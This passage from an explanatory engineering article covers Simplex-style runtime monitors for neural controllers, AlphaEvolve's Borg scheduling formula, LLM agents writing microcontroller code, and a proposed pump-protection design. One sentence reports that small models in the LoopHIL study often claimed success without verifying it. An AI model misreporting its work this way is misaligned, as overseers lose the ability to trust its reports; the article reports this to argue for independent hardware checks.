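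The monitor can also switch too often. If it returns control to the network when the machine is only just inside the recoverable region, the network may push the machine straight back out. The two controllers then alternate rapidly, which can make the machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues avoided this on a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. They calculated an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. The backup takes over at 1 and keeps control until the index falls to 0.1. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes another remedy, keeping the backup in control for a minimum time.

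The most dangerous mistake is to treat an unrecoverable state as safe, because the backup then takes over too late. Treating a recoverable state as unsafe only reduces performance. Nesti and colleagues looked for the dangerous kind of mistake by simulating pendulums that started at the edge of the region, with their physical properties varied by 5%. They found none, but they note that sampling can't rule them out.

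Simplex can also protect a machine from late answers. In the pendulum system, the network had 4 milliseconds to answer, and the slowest of 10,000 answers took 3.98 milliseconds. If no new answer arrives in time, the monitor can treat this as a fault and switch to the backup.

But the monitor and backup have to meet their own deadlines. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every cycle, so an operating system crash that stops them leaves the machine unprotected. Nesti and colleagues therefore ran them on the same chip as the network but under a different operating system. This made the design much more complicated, especially on the rover, where they had to divide the sensors and ports between the two systems.

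The monitor can take little computing time to run. On Jäger and colleagues' robot, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle. Most of the computing happened in advance. Working out where one version of the backup could recover took about 100 minutes on a laptop, and the team tried 24 versions.

### Learning that ends before the product ships

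Engineers can also use machine learning only during design and install ordinary code in the product. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve produces such code. Its language models generate changes to a starting program, automatic tests score each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of processor capacity while it still has plenty of free memory, which then sits idle. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve found a new formula for choosing between machines. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

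$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and, other things being equal, Borg chooses the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free cores and 16 free gigabytes has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. A machine with 4 free cores and 64 free gigabytes has $c = 0.5$ and $m = 0.125$, and scores about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left 56 gigabytes of memory with only two cores to use them.

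The formula beat Google's existing rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that hadn't been used to develop it. Google then installed it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it, predict what it will do and install it easily. The formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that is too small.

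A more cautious option is to keep the existing program and learn only its settings, as with the tuned Kalman filter. *Learning to Score* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights in a job scheduler's existing scoring functions, and raises concerns about the safety of putting a complete learned agent into production.

*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tested four AI agents on a program that decides the order in which jobs pass through a factory's machines. The original program's schedules were on average 3.0% worse than reference solutions. The agents' versions reduced this to between 1.0% and 1.7%, and every schedule was valid. The agents' versions also beat the original on larger problems that the agents hadn't used during development. Evidence from daily operation is scarcer. Among the comparable systems that *Large Language Models for AI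 Infrastructure* (2026) examines, only AlphaEvolve has reported use in production.

All these methods need an automatic test that can score thousands of candidate programs, and a good test can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that AlphaEvolve needed to produce valid solutions. Google was able to build its simulator from records of past workloads, but scoring pump alarms with AlphaEvolve would take far more recorded failures than the fleet has.

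### AI agents that write control code

If engineers can write a specification, they can ask an AI agent to turn it into a program, without any training data of their own. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this for microcontrollers. In the easiest of five tasks, the program had to switch a pump on when the level in a tank fell below 30, switch it off above 80 and leave it unchanged in between. It also had to switch the pump off if a reading was invalid or if none arrived for a second. In the hardest task, the program had to filter, settle and drain a tank in sequence, and start again if something disturbed the process.

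Each agent received a description in plain English, wrote the code and its own tests, ran both on a simulated microcontroller, and then submitted the program for hidden tests. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 produced a correct program in 14 of 15 attempts, a failure rate of 7%. The smaller gpt-5.4-mini failed in 47% of attempts, and qwen3.5-27B, which runs on a single desktop graphics card, failed in 40%. These rates are rough because each model made only 15 attempts, and the true failure rate for gpt-5.4 could be from about 1% to 30%. Its one failure was on the hardest task, which no other model solved under these conditions. Newer models probably do better.

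The agents' own tests weren't enough to show that a program was correct. An agent might test that the pump switches at 30 and 80, for example, but not that it stays on at 50 or switches off when the readings stop. An agent that misreads the specification is also likely to make the same mistake in the program and in the tests.

Simulation also leaves out many faults of real devices. *EmbedGym* (2026) explains that code can compile and load without errors but still fail on the device, for instance because it uses the wrong hardware register, a memory location that controls part of the chip. Agents do better when they can test on real hardware. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to radio hardware and measuring instruments. The models' task completion rate rose from 54% to 79% overall, and from 17% to 83% on the hardest task. Small models often reported success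 without verifying it, so Shah and colleagues still recommend independent checks on the hardware.

These agents reduce the work needed to build hand-written algorithms. The pump company could have an agent write the detector for knocks at 108 and 162 Hz, which would once have taken a specialist days or weeks. Since a good baseline would then be easier to build, a learned model would have to offer more to be worth using.

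The company would still have to supply the specification. An agent can suggest a vibration limit, but it has no information about how much vibration the bearings in this fleet can take or how many needless stops the company will accept. Someone also has to write acceptance tests that the agent can't access. For the pump alarm, these would include the boundary and unplugged-sensor tests.

### A design for the pump

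The company can assign automatic stops to a hand-written program on each pump, which calculates the RMS every 100 milliseconds and stops the pump if the RMS exceeds 5.0 mm/s. No other program can stop the pump automatically or prevent this one from stopping it. A stop takes less than half of the 20 milliseconds allowed. In the invented year, the limit caught three failures and caused eight needless stops. This meets the company's requirement if the warnings came at least an hour before the failures, although one year is too short to prove it.

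Each microcontroller also sends a one-second recording to a server once a day. A hand-written detector checks the recording for knocks at the fault frequencies, and a learned model compares it with recordings of the same pump when healthy. The server then ranks the pumps for a technician to inspect. The server has no connection for stopping a pump or changing the limit, so the company can leave the model out of the safety case for the stop.

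The model doesn't need to be nearly as fast or reliable in this role. It has hours to produce an answer, and the limit still works if the server breaks down for a day. A false warning leads to an inspection instead of stopping the pump. If the model misses a failing bearing, the limit may still catch it, so the bearing is wrecked only if both miss it.

False warnings could still make the model too expensive. If an inspection costs 200 dollars, the 73 false alarms a year expected from daily checks at 99.9% specificity would cost 14,600 dollars. The one failure a year that the limit misses costs 20,000 dollars, so the model would have to catch nearly three quarters of these failures to cover the inspections. If technicians inspected only the two highest-ranked pumps each month, the cost would fall to 4,800 dollars a year, and catching one such failure every four years would cover it. The company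 would also have to recover the cost of building and running the model.

This design is simpler than Simplex because the backup only has to stop the pump, and a technician decides when to restart it. It works only where stopping the pump is safe. If a pump supplies cooling water to a furnace, a sudden stop could do more damage than a failed bearing, so the company would need a standby pump that starts before the main one stops.

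The inspections also provide labels if technicians record any damage to the bearings they replace. Meanwhile, the company can log when the model would have stopped each pump. This lets the company run the test of 11 real failures in a row while the fixed limit protects the pumps.
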